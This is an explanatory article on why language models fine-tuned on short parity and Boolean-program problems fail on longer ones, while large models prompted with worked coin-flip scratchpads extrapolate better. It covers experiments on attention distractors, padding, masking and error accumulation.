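# Learning skills from worked examples in the prompt where fine-tuning fails

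## Two ways to teach a language model, and what a scratchpad adds

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Two methods are commonly used to teach one a task such as adding long numbers. A developer can train the model further on many examples, which permanently changes its internal settings. Or a user can leave those settings unchanged and put a few solved examples at the start of the prompt, the text that the model continues. Researchers usually expect further training to work better when examples are plentiful. Anil, Wu and colleagues at Google found an exception in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). A model trained on a million short problems did worse at longer problems of the same kind than a large model given four worked examples in its prompt. They concluded that language models can learn certain skills better from a prompt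 than from training, "even in the presence of infinite data".

One of their problems is very simple. A coin starts heads up, and several people take turns either flipping it or leaving it alone. The task is to say whether the coin is still heads up at the end.

### Weights and prompts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text.

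*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of model discussed here, which is built around a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, the model forms a weighted sum of information from other positions. It has direct access to all of them, however distant, though a model that writes from left to right can use only the text up to the current token (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). The weights depend on the text. So part of what a transformer has to learn about any task is which positions to draw on, and it can learn the right operation but still apply it to the wrong token.

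Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a task. Each example pairs an input with the desired output. Software compares the model's prediction with that output and adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable, repeating this across the whole set. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. After training, the examples affect the model's output only through the changed weights.

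In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The examples or instructions go in the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. A prompt that gives a few solved examples before the question is called a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, about as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. The model can attend to the examples as it generates each token, but a new conversation starts without them. "Learning" is a slightly loose term here, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up a new task from its prompt or recognizes one that it met in pretraining.

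A developer can also combine the two methods. In few-shot fine-tuning, each training input contains solved examples, and training updates the model's weights on these few-shot prompts.

### Writing the steps down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of processing before its next token, however hard the question. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave this as part of the reason why models that could write programs still struggled to add long numbers. They let the model write intermediate steps before its answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then gives the answer, 86. They used scratchpads mainly in fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed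 completely on nine and ten digits, while among models with one, larger models did better.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the steps in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. With eight worked examples written in ordinary sentences, PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, beat the best earlier result on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters and up; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. They also tested the coin task, using examples with two possible flips in the prompt and test questions with three and four. Prompts without steps failed on these longer cases, while accuracy with steps rose as models grew but stayed below accuracy on two flips. "Chain of thought" and "reasoning trace" have since become common names for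 a scratchpad.

Writing out steps helps a model only if the steps carry information. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computing time alone would help by having the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it more tokens to compute with but nothing to read back. On word problems, the model did about as well with the dots as with no steps at all.

### Length, and why steps help with it

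The coin has a state, heads or tails, and each person's turn is an operation on that state. Anil and colleagues define the length of a problem as the number of changes the solver is given to apply, in order, to a starting state. A problem with ten people has length ten, even if some of them leave the coin alone, because a turn that alters nothing still counts as a change. The definition also applies to many other tasks. In a computer program, the state is the values of the variables, and each line updates them. In column addition, the state is the carry plus the digits written so far.

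Length generalization means staying accurate on problems longer than any in the training set or the prompt. More broadly, problems like the examples the model learned from are in-distribution, and problems unlike them are out-of-distribution. If the examples have at most 20 flips, a new sequence of 15 is in-distribution and a sequence of 40 is out-of-distribution.

Answering the coin question in one step is difficult because the answer depends on every entry. Changing any one person's action reverses the answer, so a model that accounts for 39 of 40 entries does no better than one that guesses. With a scratchpad, the model writes down the coin's state after each person, which depends only on the previous state and that person's action. A flip reverses the state; otherwise it stays the same. These rules cover all four combinations of state and action, however long the problem is.

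*Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023) gives the general argument, a proof by induction. If a learned one-step rule is correct for every pair of state and input, the first new state is correct, so the second step starts from a correct state and produces another, and so on for any number of steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a related result for parity, which is the coin problem restated as whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Its upper bound on a transformer's error grows exponentially with length when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes its steps. Because these are upper bounds, they explain why writing steps could help but don't measure how much it does. Nye and colleagues also suggest that writing each state as a discrete token, such as "heads" or "tails",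 gives small inaccuracies inside the network less chance to build up from step to step.

The induction assumes a rule that receives only the last state and the next input. A transformer receives the entire text, including all the names, all the actions, and every state it has written so far. For any given step, nearly all of these are distractor tokens, which the step doesn't need but the model may attend to. Applying the table of four cases is trivial, but finding its two inputs may become difficult as the text grows.

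### How errors add up

Suppose a model has the right rule but occasionally makes a mistake. Its per-step error rate is the chance that a step is wrong, given that the earlier steps are right. If each step is right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy of one step | All of 20 steps right | All of 40 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
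| 90% | 12% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for length. The chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that to about 693 steps, roughly ten times as many.

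With the coin, two slips cancel because the second turns the coin back to where it should have been, so the final answer is right whenever the number of slips is even. That happens with probability (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ)/2, which for p = 0.99 is 83% at 20 steps and 72% at 40. The probability never drops below one half, and a model that has completely lost track of the coin still scores 50% on final answers.

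In real models, p isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Even for the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the chance of a run with no mistakes dropped below 50% within 15 turns. The models' own mistakes were part of the cause, since accuracy on later turns fell when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering didn't have this weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one error in ten thousand steps if the steps were independent.

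Changes outside the model can also raise p. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes language models computing MD5, a standard hash function, through 196 steps of tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of that length would be free of errors about one time in seven. Sampling each basic operation repeatedly made the arithmetic reliable enough.

For length generalization, the formula is most useful as a baseline. If a model applies one rule throughout, with occasional slips, its accuracy should decline smoothly as problems get longer. If accuracy instead collapses just past the longest training example, p has changed, probably because the model was never using a rule that extends to longer problems.

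### What more data should do, and what it can't

There was good evidence that training beats a few examples. Brown and colleagues, who were arguing for few-shot prompts, conceded that these had so far produced much worse results than the best fine-tuned models. Nye and colleagues compared the two methods on evaluating polynomials with a scratchpad. A model with 137 billion parameters got 20.1% right from four examples in the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of the size, got 50.7% right after fine-tuning on 10,000 polynomials.

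The expectation also has a mathematical basis. In the standard theory of learning, training examples and test problems come at random from the same distribution. Theorists prove that with enough examples, the learner's error on new problems will, with high probability, be small. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, extended this to scratchpads and showed that because the same next-token rule applies at every step, the number of examples needed can be independent of the number of steps.

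Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, get there with a simple procedure: train several predictors on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. When there are only two kinds of token, the number of examples required grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of fresh problems on which the learner may go wrong, δ is the chance of an unlucky training sample, and d (the VC dimension) measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. The guarantee is a strict one, since a single wrong token anywhere in the scratchpad counts as failure. The number of steps, T, appears nowhere in the formula.

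The theorem fixes T in advance and assumes that training and test problems come from the same distribution. It means that learning 40-step problems from 40-step examples takes no more examples than learning 20-step problems from 20-step examples. It does not guarantee length generalization, such as solving 40-step problems after training on 20-step examples.

Unlimited data doesn't close the gap either if all the examples are short. There are only about two million different coin sequences of 20 steps or fewer. Even if a learner sees all of them, correctly labelled, a table that lists the right answer for each number of flips from 0 to 20 fits the data perfectly, and it has no entry for 21. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training examples but isn't the general procedure and breaks on longer problems. More short examples can't distinguish the shortcut from the general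 procedure, because the two agree on all of them. Which one the learner acquires therefore depends on which of the fitting rules it tends to settle on.

A learner with the right tendency would need very little data. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study an idealized learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If the true rule is a machine with c internal states, that learner needs to see inputs only up to length 2c − 2 to be right at every length. The coin is a machine with two states, so it needs only the seven sequences of length two or less, counting the empty one. One flip shows that a flip turns heads to tails, two flips show that it turns tails back to heads, and the sequences containing a pass show that a pass does nothing. For context-free grammars, a richer kind of rule that can describe nested structures such as matched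 brackets, Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the required example length in advance.

Unlike that idealized learner, fine-tuning by small adjustments to the weights isn't guaranteed to find the simplest rule. Brown and colleagues had already listed poor generalization outside the training distribution among its known drawbacks. Examples in a prompt don't guarantee the simplest rule either, since four worked examples of four flips each don't rule out a procedure that stops working at five. If a model continues the pattern correctly to twenty flips, its tendency to choose the right continuation existed before the prompt.

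## Fine-tuning on parity and short programs

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language models on two small tasks and then tested them on problems longer than any in the training set. Each task has a simple step-by-step solution that works at any length. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write out their working in a scratchpad first. Neither kind stayed accurate on the longer problems.

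### The two tasks

Parity is the coin problem written as a string of bits, with a one for each flip and a zero for each pass. The string 01101 has three ones, so its parity is odd and its label in the dataset is 1.

Boolean variable assignment asks for the output of a short Python program in which every variable is either True or False. One of the paper's examples has five operations:

```
k = True
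l = False
m = True
k = k and l
k = not k
print(k)
```

The fourth line makes k False, because "and" gives True only when both inputs are True. The fifth line reverses that, so the program prints True. The variable m has no effect on the answer.

Anil and colleagues generated programs in two styles. The "chain-like" programs have two or three variables and repeatedly recombine those variables' values, so nearly every line affects the answer. The "diverse" programs have four to ten variables and a wider range of operations, including conditional ones. The parity dataset had 1 million examples, and each program dataset had 1.5 million.

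### Larger models fail in the same way

The first experiment, which used no scratchpad, compared LaMDA models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, all pretrained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning continued until accuracy on new short problems levelled off, which took 20,000 updates for parity and 18,000 for programs. Memory limits held the largest model to 32 examples per update, so its parity training used 640,000 of the million examples and didn't run short of data.

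The paper is inconsistent about the training lengths for parity, giving 10 to 21 bits in the main text and 3 to 20 in the appendix. The test strings had up to 40 bits, so either way the longest were about twice as long as any in training. The programs were chain-like, with 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in the test.

On both tasks, the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer problems. The largest model has about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its accuracy declined in much the same way. Anil and colleagues say that more data and computing power did not help either, although their published curves for this experiment compare only model sizes.

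Pretraining seems to have contributed little to the fine-tuned models' performance. In preliminary runs, models that started from random weights often did about as well as pretrained ones on both short and long problems. This matters when comparing fine-tuning with prompting, which relies entirely on pretraining.

Random guessing scores 50% on parity. The baseline for programs is harder to set, because a model can beat 50% without running the program. If the last operation is `k = k and l`, for instance, and nothing is known about either value, False is the better guess, since three of the four possible combinations give False. To find out how much such clues help, Anil and colleagues trained more models on programs whose lines they had shuffled. Shuffling preserves which operations occur and how often but removes their order, so no model could compute the answer by stepping through the lines.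 On long programs, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs, so whatever the ordinary models had learned about the order of operations did not help them past the training lengths.

### Counting the ones

In the ordinary parity test, a longer string has more tokens than the training strings and usually more ones. To separate these two differences, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30.

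Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Outside the range, the models tended to give one fixed answer whenever a string was mostly zeros or mostly ones. That answer is correct for every second count of ones, so accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% as the count changed.

A model that processed the string bit by bit would have no trouble here. The training strings contain zeros and ones at all 30 positions, and the running parity takes both values many times, so all four combinations of parity and next bit occur constantly in training. A string with 25 ones contains no new combination or position, only a new total. The models fail exactly when the total leaves the training range, which suggests that they estimated the total number of ones and had learned the answer for each total in that range. Such a model would be using the table of answers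 described in the previous section, which has no entry for 21.

A transformer can count easily because attention computes weighted averages, and an equal-weight average over 30 bits gives the proportion of ones in a single operation. Turning the count into an answer is harder. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) analyses this step for a transformer with one layer and no information about position. The output of such a network depends only on the number of ones, and each additional one has to reverse that output. The hidden units, which turn the average into an answer, can produce only a limited number of reversals. With h hidden units, no setting of the weights gives the right parity for all strings of length n once n is greater than h + 1, so eight hidden units are too few for ten bits.

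Unlike parity, majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros) changes only once as the number of ones rises. Zhu and Chiang trained the same kind of network on majority with strings of up to 51 bits, and it was still right about 83% of the time on strings ten times that length.

In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity at every length, and they construct a four-layer transformer, with a standard form of attention, that can. Real language models have many layers, so they can represent a rule that works at every length. LaMDA's failure on long strings therefore comes from the rule it learned in training.

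Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, also found that models generalize better to more tokens than to more relevant bits. In their version of parity, a token before each bit shows whether that bit counts. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens, with a method that also exposed the models to the position numbers of much longer sequences. If training included at most eight relevant bits, the models stayed almost perfect on sequences of 500 tokens. But accuracy dropped quickly when a test sequence had more relevant bits than any training sequence, even if the test sequence was no longer than those in training.

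### How deep a program is

Programs similarly have a measure of length that isn't obvious from the number of lines. Some lines depend on earlier ones, and these dependencies form a graph. Anil and colleagues define computational graph depth as the longest chain of dependencies leading to the variable that the program prints. In the example above, the final value of k depends on k and l, and the "not" depends on that result, so the chain contains two operations although the program has five. A long program can be shallow if many of its lines don't affect the answer.

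A LaMDA model of about 255 million parameters, fine-tuned on diverse programs with at most 15 operations, learned shallow programs, those with short chains of dependencies, before deeper ones. At each depth, its accuracy was roughly the same on programs with exactly 20 operations, more than any in training. The model could handle extra lines as long as the chain of dependencies was no longer than those it had trained on.

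The result fits a parallel method, in which the model first works out every variable that depends only on known values, then every variable that depends on those, and so on. The number of rounds is the depth of the graph. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers for these rounds, which would explain why depth is what makes a program hard. A line-by-line interpreter would behave differently, since it takes a step for every line, whether or not the line matters. The parallel method helps least on chain-like programs, in which nearly every line adds to the chain.

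### Equal on short problems, unequal on long ones

Developers usually choose training settings by checking accuracy on held-out problems that resemble the training set. Anil and colleagues found that this accuracy hardly predicts accuracy on long parity problems. They trained the same model on the same data with three learning rates (0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002) and two batch sizes (32 and 128 examples per update). The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. All six runs had roughly the same error on short strings, but their accuracy on long strings differed widely.

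Large learning rates tended to do best on long strings, so for their main experiments Anil and colleagues preferred the largest rates at which training remained stable. Because these settings favoured fine-tuning, its failure is more convincing.

But large learning rates don't help every kind of network. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, studied a linear recurrent network, which reads one input at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers by multiplying it by a matrix. They made the network large enough to reproduce any pattern over the training length. Under a mild condition on the data, all the best-fitting solutions then behave identically up to that length but can differ arbitrarily beyond it. Large learning rates led to solutions that did worse on long sequences.

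In both cases, more than one rule fit the short examples, and the learning rate helped determine which one the network learned.

### Fine-tuning with a scratchpad

Writing out the steps ought to remove the need for counting. For parity, the scratchpad that Anil and colleagues used is the running parity after each bit. Here is their example, the string 11011011:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
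|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first bit is a one, so the parity becomes 1. The second is also a one and changes it back to 0. The third is a zero and leaves it at 0. Continuing this way produces 10010010. The last digit, 0, is the answer, because the string has six ones, an even number.

For programs, the scratchpad is a copy of the program with a comment after each line giving the new value of the variable just assigned. The result is a valid Python program.

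Fine-tuning on these scratchpads failed in much the same way as fine-tuning on answers alone. Accuracy was near perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, and larger models did no better. This was surprising because Nye and colleagues had reported modest success on longer additions with the same method. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) also found that an ordinary parity scratchpad failed on longer strings, though a redesigned one worked at twice the training length.

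Anil and colleagues then looked at individual steps. Models trained on strings of about 20 bits made errors in the early steps of 40-bit strings as well as in the steps past the 20th. Yet the fifth step of a 40-bit problem is the same calculation as the fifth step of a 15-bit problem, since both use only the fifth bit and the fourth running parity. If adding later bits to the input causes errors in that step, the model must be using something other than the two tokens it needs.

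The per-step error rate also jumped on inputs longer than the training strings. Occasional slips in applying a correct rule would not explain this jump. On the same kind of problem, a model trained with solved examples in its prompt had a roughly constant per-step error rate.

### The padding test

One of two ordinary explanations still to rule out is that the model was not trained on long distances between tokens. LaMDA adds a learned correction to each attention score based on how far apart the two tokens are, with distances grouped into bins. In the parity format, the bit needed for the next step is always n tokens before the most recent token, where n is the length of the string. If the training strings have at most 20 bits, the model never has to attend to a current bit 40 tokens back, and the corrections for such distances may be poorly trained.

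The other explanation is that a model trained to produce an end marker within 20 steps might learn to stop around that point whatever the input. Earlier research had also found that training on end markers changes what a model learns about the rest of the sequence.

To test both, Anil and colleagues added dummy tokens to the left and right of every string and every scratchpad. The string 11011011 might become

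```
- - - 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 - -
```

with the same arrangement of dashes around 10010010 in the scratchpad. They chose the number of dashes on each side at random but kept the total length constant. After padding, every example ends at the same point, and the needed bit is always at the same distance, however many real bits there are.

Padding improved accuracy on long strings, so distance and stopping were part of the problem, but the models still made many errors. The number of real bits still varied with length in the padded data, and at any step all but one of the input bits are distractor tokens.

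### The masking test

The next experiment removed the distractors. Suppose the input is 11011 and the model has written 1 0 0 so far. The next step needs the fourth bit of the input, which is 1, and the last digit of the scratchpad, which is 0. Anil and colleagues replaced other tokens with a dummy symbol, shown here as x, and trained four models on padded data:

| What they masked | Input at this step | Scratchpad at this step |
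|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Unneeded scratchpad tokens | 1 1 0 1 1 | x x 0 |
| Unneeded input tokens | x x x 1 x | 1 0 0 |
| Both | x x x 1 x | x x 0 |

With both masks, the model generalized perfectly to longer strings. The two partial masks showed that distractors in the input hurt performance more than those in the scratchpad.

This locates the fault in attention because masking adds nothing the model lacked. The two tokens needed for the step are visible in all four conditions, and the rule for combining them and the lengths of the training strings stay the same. The masks remove only tokens that a correct step ignores. A model that already gave those tokens no weight would produce the same output with or without the masks. Since removing the tokens turned failure into perfect accuracy, they must have been influencing the unmasked model's steps.

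The test also shows that short strings are enough to teach a model the rule for combining two bits in a form that works at any length. It doesn't show that the unmasked model had learned this rule correctly, because the four models were trained separately. Masking isn't a remedy, because whoever applies the masks has to know which bit comes next, and so does by hand the part of the procedure that the model failed to learn.

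### Why the right token is hard to find

Attention converts scores into positive weights that add up to one, so it can't ignore any token completely. If the needed token gets 100 times the weight of each other token, it has 84% of the total weight among 20 tokens, 72% among 40, and only 20% among 400. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, identify this dilution as one of two weaknesses of attention on long inputs. The other is that learned preferences for certain positions can raise the weight of an irrelevant token when it appears at an unfamiliar distance. They changed the attention mechanism to counter both weaknesses, which substantially improved their models' accuracy on longer inputs.

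*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) measures the thinning in trained models. It uses a task called LEGO, which resembles variable assignment, and trains on problems of length five. As test problems grew from length 10 to length 20, the share of attention on the clauses the model needed fell. On one version of the task, accuracy still stayed nearly perfect up to length 160, so thinning alone doesn't always cause failure. Similarly, the drop from 84% to 72% calculated above would hardly explain a collapse between 20 and 40 bits.

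Parity is also difficult because the bits look alike: a 1 differs from the other 1s only in its position. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, argue that language models learn from ordinary text to find tokens by their content and are bad at finding the token at a given position. The experiments of Golowich and colleagues fit this account. When a neighbouring token marked each relevant bit, the models could pick out a handful of bits from a sequence of 500 tokens.

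In a close variant of the LaMDA experiment, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic fine-tuned three other pretrained models on the running parity of strings of 10 to 20 bits. The models had 350 to 560 million parameters and each represented position differently. On strings of up to 60 bits, they did barely better with an ordinary scratchpad than without one. The researchers also measured how strongly each token in the context influenced each output. On a 40-bit string, the influence followed the correct bit up to the twentieth step, then immediately became scrambled. This failure differs slightly from LaMDA's, which also affected early steps, but both concern which token the model uses.

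They then put each running parity directly after its bit, so that at every step the last two tokens in the context were the previous parity and the current bit. Models fine-tuned on this format were perfect up to 60 bits. All the old bits and parities remained in the context, so distractors do no harm here if the needed tokens are always right next to where the model is writing. Padding had also kept the distance constant, but the needed bit was dozens of tokens away.

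### Nearly every short string

More examples of the same kind might still have taught the models where to look. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested how much models can learn from short strings. They trained six-layer transformers from random weights and searched for the smallest training set that was enough for each task. With the running parities written after the input, 744 examples were enough to learn parity on strings of 2 to 20 bits. They also trained on all of the roughly two million strings in that range, except a small sample held back for checking. The model trained on this larger set did no better than chance on 40-bit strings.

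They also tested whether learning one length helps with another, using addition modulo 5, a similar task with five states instead of two. With written steps, one transformer learning all lengths up to ten needed about three and a half times as many examples as separate transformers, each learning one length, needed in total. If the model had been learning a single step and repeating it, examples of one length would have helped with the others, but they interfered instead.

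The LSTM, an older type of network, reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read. It can't look back at earlier bits, so it has to update that summary as each new bit arrives. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues trained LSTMs to report the parity after every bit, and the LSTMs were perfectly accurate at twice the training length. Transformers trained on the same labels did no better than chance.

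## The same tasks taught by a few worked examples

LaMDA models fine-tuned on short bit strings often used the wrong bits when the strings got longer. Anil and colleagues also tested a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters without fine-tuning it. They put a few solved problems, each about four steps long, in the prompt and then asked a longer question of the same kind. With the steps written out, the model stayed fairly accurate on coin problems of up to 20 steps.

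### A coin in plain English

The fine-tuned models had received parity as a row of ones and zeros. For the prompts, Anil and colleagues turned it back into a story about a coin, so that the model could draw on the ordinary language it had learned in pretraining. Each person gets one short sentence, and the sentences are numbered down to one. The three-step problem below shows the question and solution side by side, but in the prompt the solution comes after the whole question.

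| Question | Solution |
|---|---|
| The coin is heads up. | Coin is initially heads up. |
| (3) Then Mara flips. | (3) After Mara flips, coin turns to tails. |
| (2) Then Owen doesn't flip. | (2) Owen doesn't flip, so coin stays tails. |
| (1) Then Priya flips. | (1) After Priya flips, coin becomes heads. |
| Is the coin still heads up? | DONE |

The solution has one line per person. Each line repeats the number, the name and the action, then gives the coin's new state. The state in the last line is the answer.

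A typical prompt contains four such examples, each with four people, followed by a new question with different names. The sample prompts in the paper end with questions about six and eight people, and the longest test questions had 20. The model always picked the most likely next token. Sampling several solutions and ranking them by likelihood made no real difference.

Wei and colleagues used coin problems with at most four possible flips and a different kind of solution. Their examples named the people who flipped the coin, counted them, and used whether the total was odd or even to reach the answer. The model therefore has to count all the flips at once, which gets harder as the list grows. In the line-by-line format, each step is the same small calculation however many people there are.

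In both formats the steps come before the answer, and the order matters. Wei and colleagues tested a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters on problems with two possible flips. It scored 99.6% when the examples gave the explanation before the answer, but 50.2%, no better than guessing, when they gave the answer before the explanation.

### Copying the form of the steps

Anil and colleagues call the model's ability "variable length template matching". The worked examples show what a solution looks like, and on a longer question the model continues in the same form for as many lines as there are people. It then has to fill in the coin's state on each line, which requires knowing only what a flip does. In one of their illustrations, the model wrote a correct solution of 20 steps after seeing examples of three steps.

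If line 12 of that solution ends with the coin showing tails, the model might write the next line by continuing the countdown to 11, finding "(11)" in the question, and copying the name and action that follow it. It then changes tails to heads if the action is a flip. The only earlier state it needs is the one in line 12.

The numbers and names give the model something to search for. A bare bit string has no such labels, so the model has to find the right bit by its position, which Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic argued is harder for language models. The countdown may also help the model stop at the right point. These are plausible reasons why the coin wording is easier, but nobody has tested them separately here. Anil and colleagues report only that counting up worked about as well as counting down, and give no results for problems without numbers.

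Wei and colleagues point out that their examples already contain the full structure of the solution, so the model only has to repeat it with new names. Smaller models of the time still couldn't do this. On the two-flip problems, LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored between 50% and 56%, while accuracy was 83.2% at 68 billion parameters and 99.6% at 137 billion. These results are the main evidence that prompting with a scratchpad works better in larger models, and Anil and colleagues cite them for that point. Their own coin results come from the largest model alone.

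Some newer models need far fewer parameters. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models worked examples of the coin task and tested them on problems with 10 to 50 actions. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, got 98.7% right with about a sixteenth of the parameters of the LaMDA model. Meta's LLaMA3-8B got 70.0%. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B got 51.2% and 48.3%, about the same as guessing the final answer. Li and colleagues think Qwen3's advantage probably comes from reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

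The weaker models' mistakes show which part of template matching fails. Qwen2.5-7B made more errors as problems got longer, mostly because it recalled the wrong name more often. At 50 actions, 78.6% of its errors were wrong names, while all other mistakes together affected about the same share of problems at every length. The model could still produce a line of the right form, but it put the wrong person in it. Like the fine-tuned LaMDA models in the masking test, it was drawing on the wrong part of the text.

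The right name was often available inside the network even when the model wrote a wrong one. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted sum over the text. Li and colleagues found a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B that promoted wrong names. Switching off any one of them raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6 in the cases they studied. They then built a system that detects signs of uncertainty and switches off a suitable head while the model is writing. It raised accuracy on the coin task from 48.3% to 60.4%, and to 81.2% when the researchers gave it the exact locations of the errors. Worked examples therefore don't protect a model from distractor tokens, and over long problems they work well only if the model can already look things up reliably.

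### Three ways to use the same model

Anil and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the coin problems to compare three methods on the same wording: prompting alone, fine-tuning without worked examples in the input, and few-shot fine-tuning. Comparing the prompted model with models fine-tuned on bit strings wouldn't be fair, because the problems are also worded differently. In the test, the few-shot fine-tuned model again had worked examples in its input, while the model fine-tuned without them got only the question.

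All three methods use a scratchpad. The results appear only as curves, so the useful information is how the methods rank at different lengths.

Fine-tuning without examples beat prompting alone on short problems but did worse than the untrained model on the longest ones. Few-shot fine-tuning beat the untrained model on both short and long problems.

The formula for how errors add up shows how the first two curves can cross. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompted model gets 98% of its steps right at any length. It will finish 90% of five-step problems without a mistake, and 67% of 20-step problems. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 99.9% of steps right on problems of familiar length, but only 90% on 20-step problems. It will finish more than 99% of the five-step problems and 12% of the 20-step ones. Fine-tuning can therefore make each step more accurate at the training lengths and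 still leave the model less accurate than a prompted one on longer problems.

Anil and colleagues found that the per-step error rate of the few-shot fine-tuned model with 128 billion parameters stayed roughly constant throughout the scratchpad, unlike the jump seen in models fine-tuned without examples. This fits a model that applies one rule and occasionally makes mistakes. The researchers don't report the same measurement for the prompted model without fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence that its errors follow this pattern.

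Even with a constant error rate, accuracy falls as problems get longer, which limits the lengths a model can handle. Anil and colleagues write in their conclusion that these templates extrapolate to "arbitrary lengths", but they can mean only that the form of the solution extends. Their own coin tests stopped at 20 steps.

Few-shot fine-tuning also updates the weights on short problems, yet the model still succeeds on long ones, so these updates alone can't explain the earlier failures. One possible reason for the difference is that a model with examples in its prompt can reduce its training error by getting better at copying the template, which it can already do. Without examples, the model has to store the whole procedure in its weights, and it may store one that works only at the training lengths.

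### When worked examples don't help

Prompting worked much less well on the short Python programs, where the scratchpad was the same annotated copy of the program as in fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model did poorly, although a caption in the paper describes it as not doing poorly, probably by mistake. Few-shot fine-tuning was not clearly better than fine-tuning without examples, and both declined in a similar way on longer programs.

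The template for programs is as easy to copy as the one for coins, perhaps easier because much of it is the program itself, but it is harder to fill in. With coins, the model can always read the current state from the line it just wrote. For a program line such as `k = k and l`, it has to find the most recent value of each variable, which may be many lines back and may differ from several older values still in the text. It also has to apply a wider range of operations. This added difficulty could explain the weak results, though Anil and colleagues did not test it.

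Their suggested explanation is that few-shot fine-tuning extends to longer problems only if the model can already do the task reasonably well from a prompt. If it can't, fine-tuning has to create a new skill, which has the same weakness as any other skill learned only from short examples.

To check this, Anil and colleagues rewrote the coin task in an artificial style that the untrained model handled badly. Few-shot fine-tuning on this version also failed on longer problems. This is better evidence than the result on programs because the underlying problem, parity, and the training method are unchanged. But the new style may also have made it harder to find the right item at each step, which would be a common cause of poor initial performance and poor generalization. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, could have provided another test, but they plotted its accuracy on the programs without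 reporting any fine-tuning of it. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis and leave a more rigorous test to later work.

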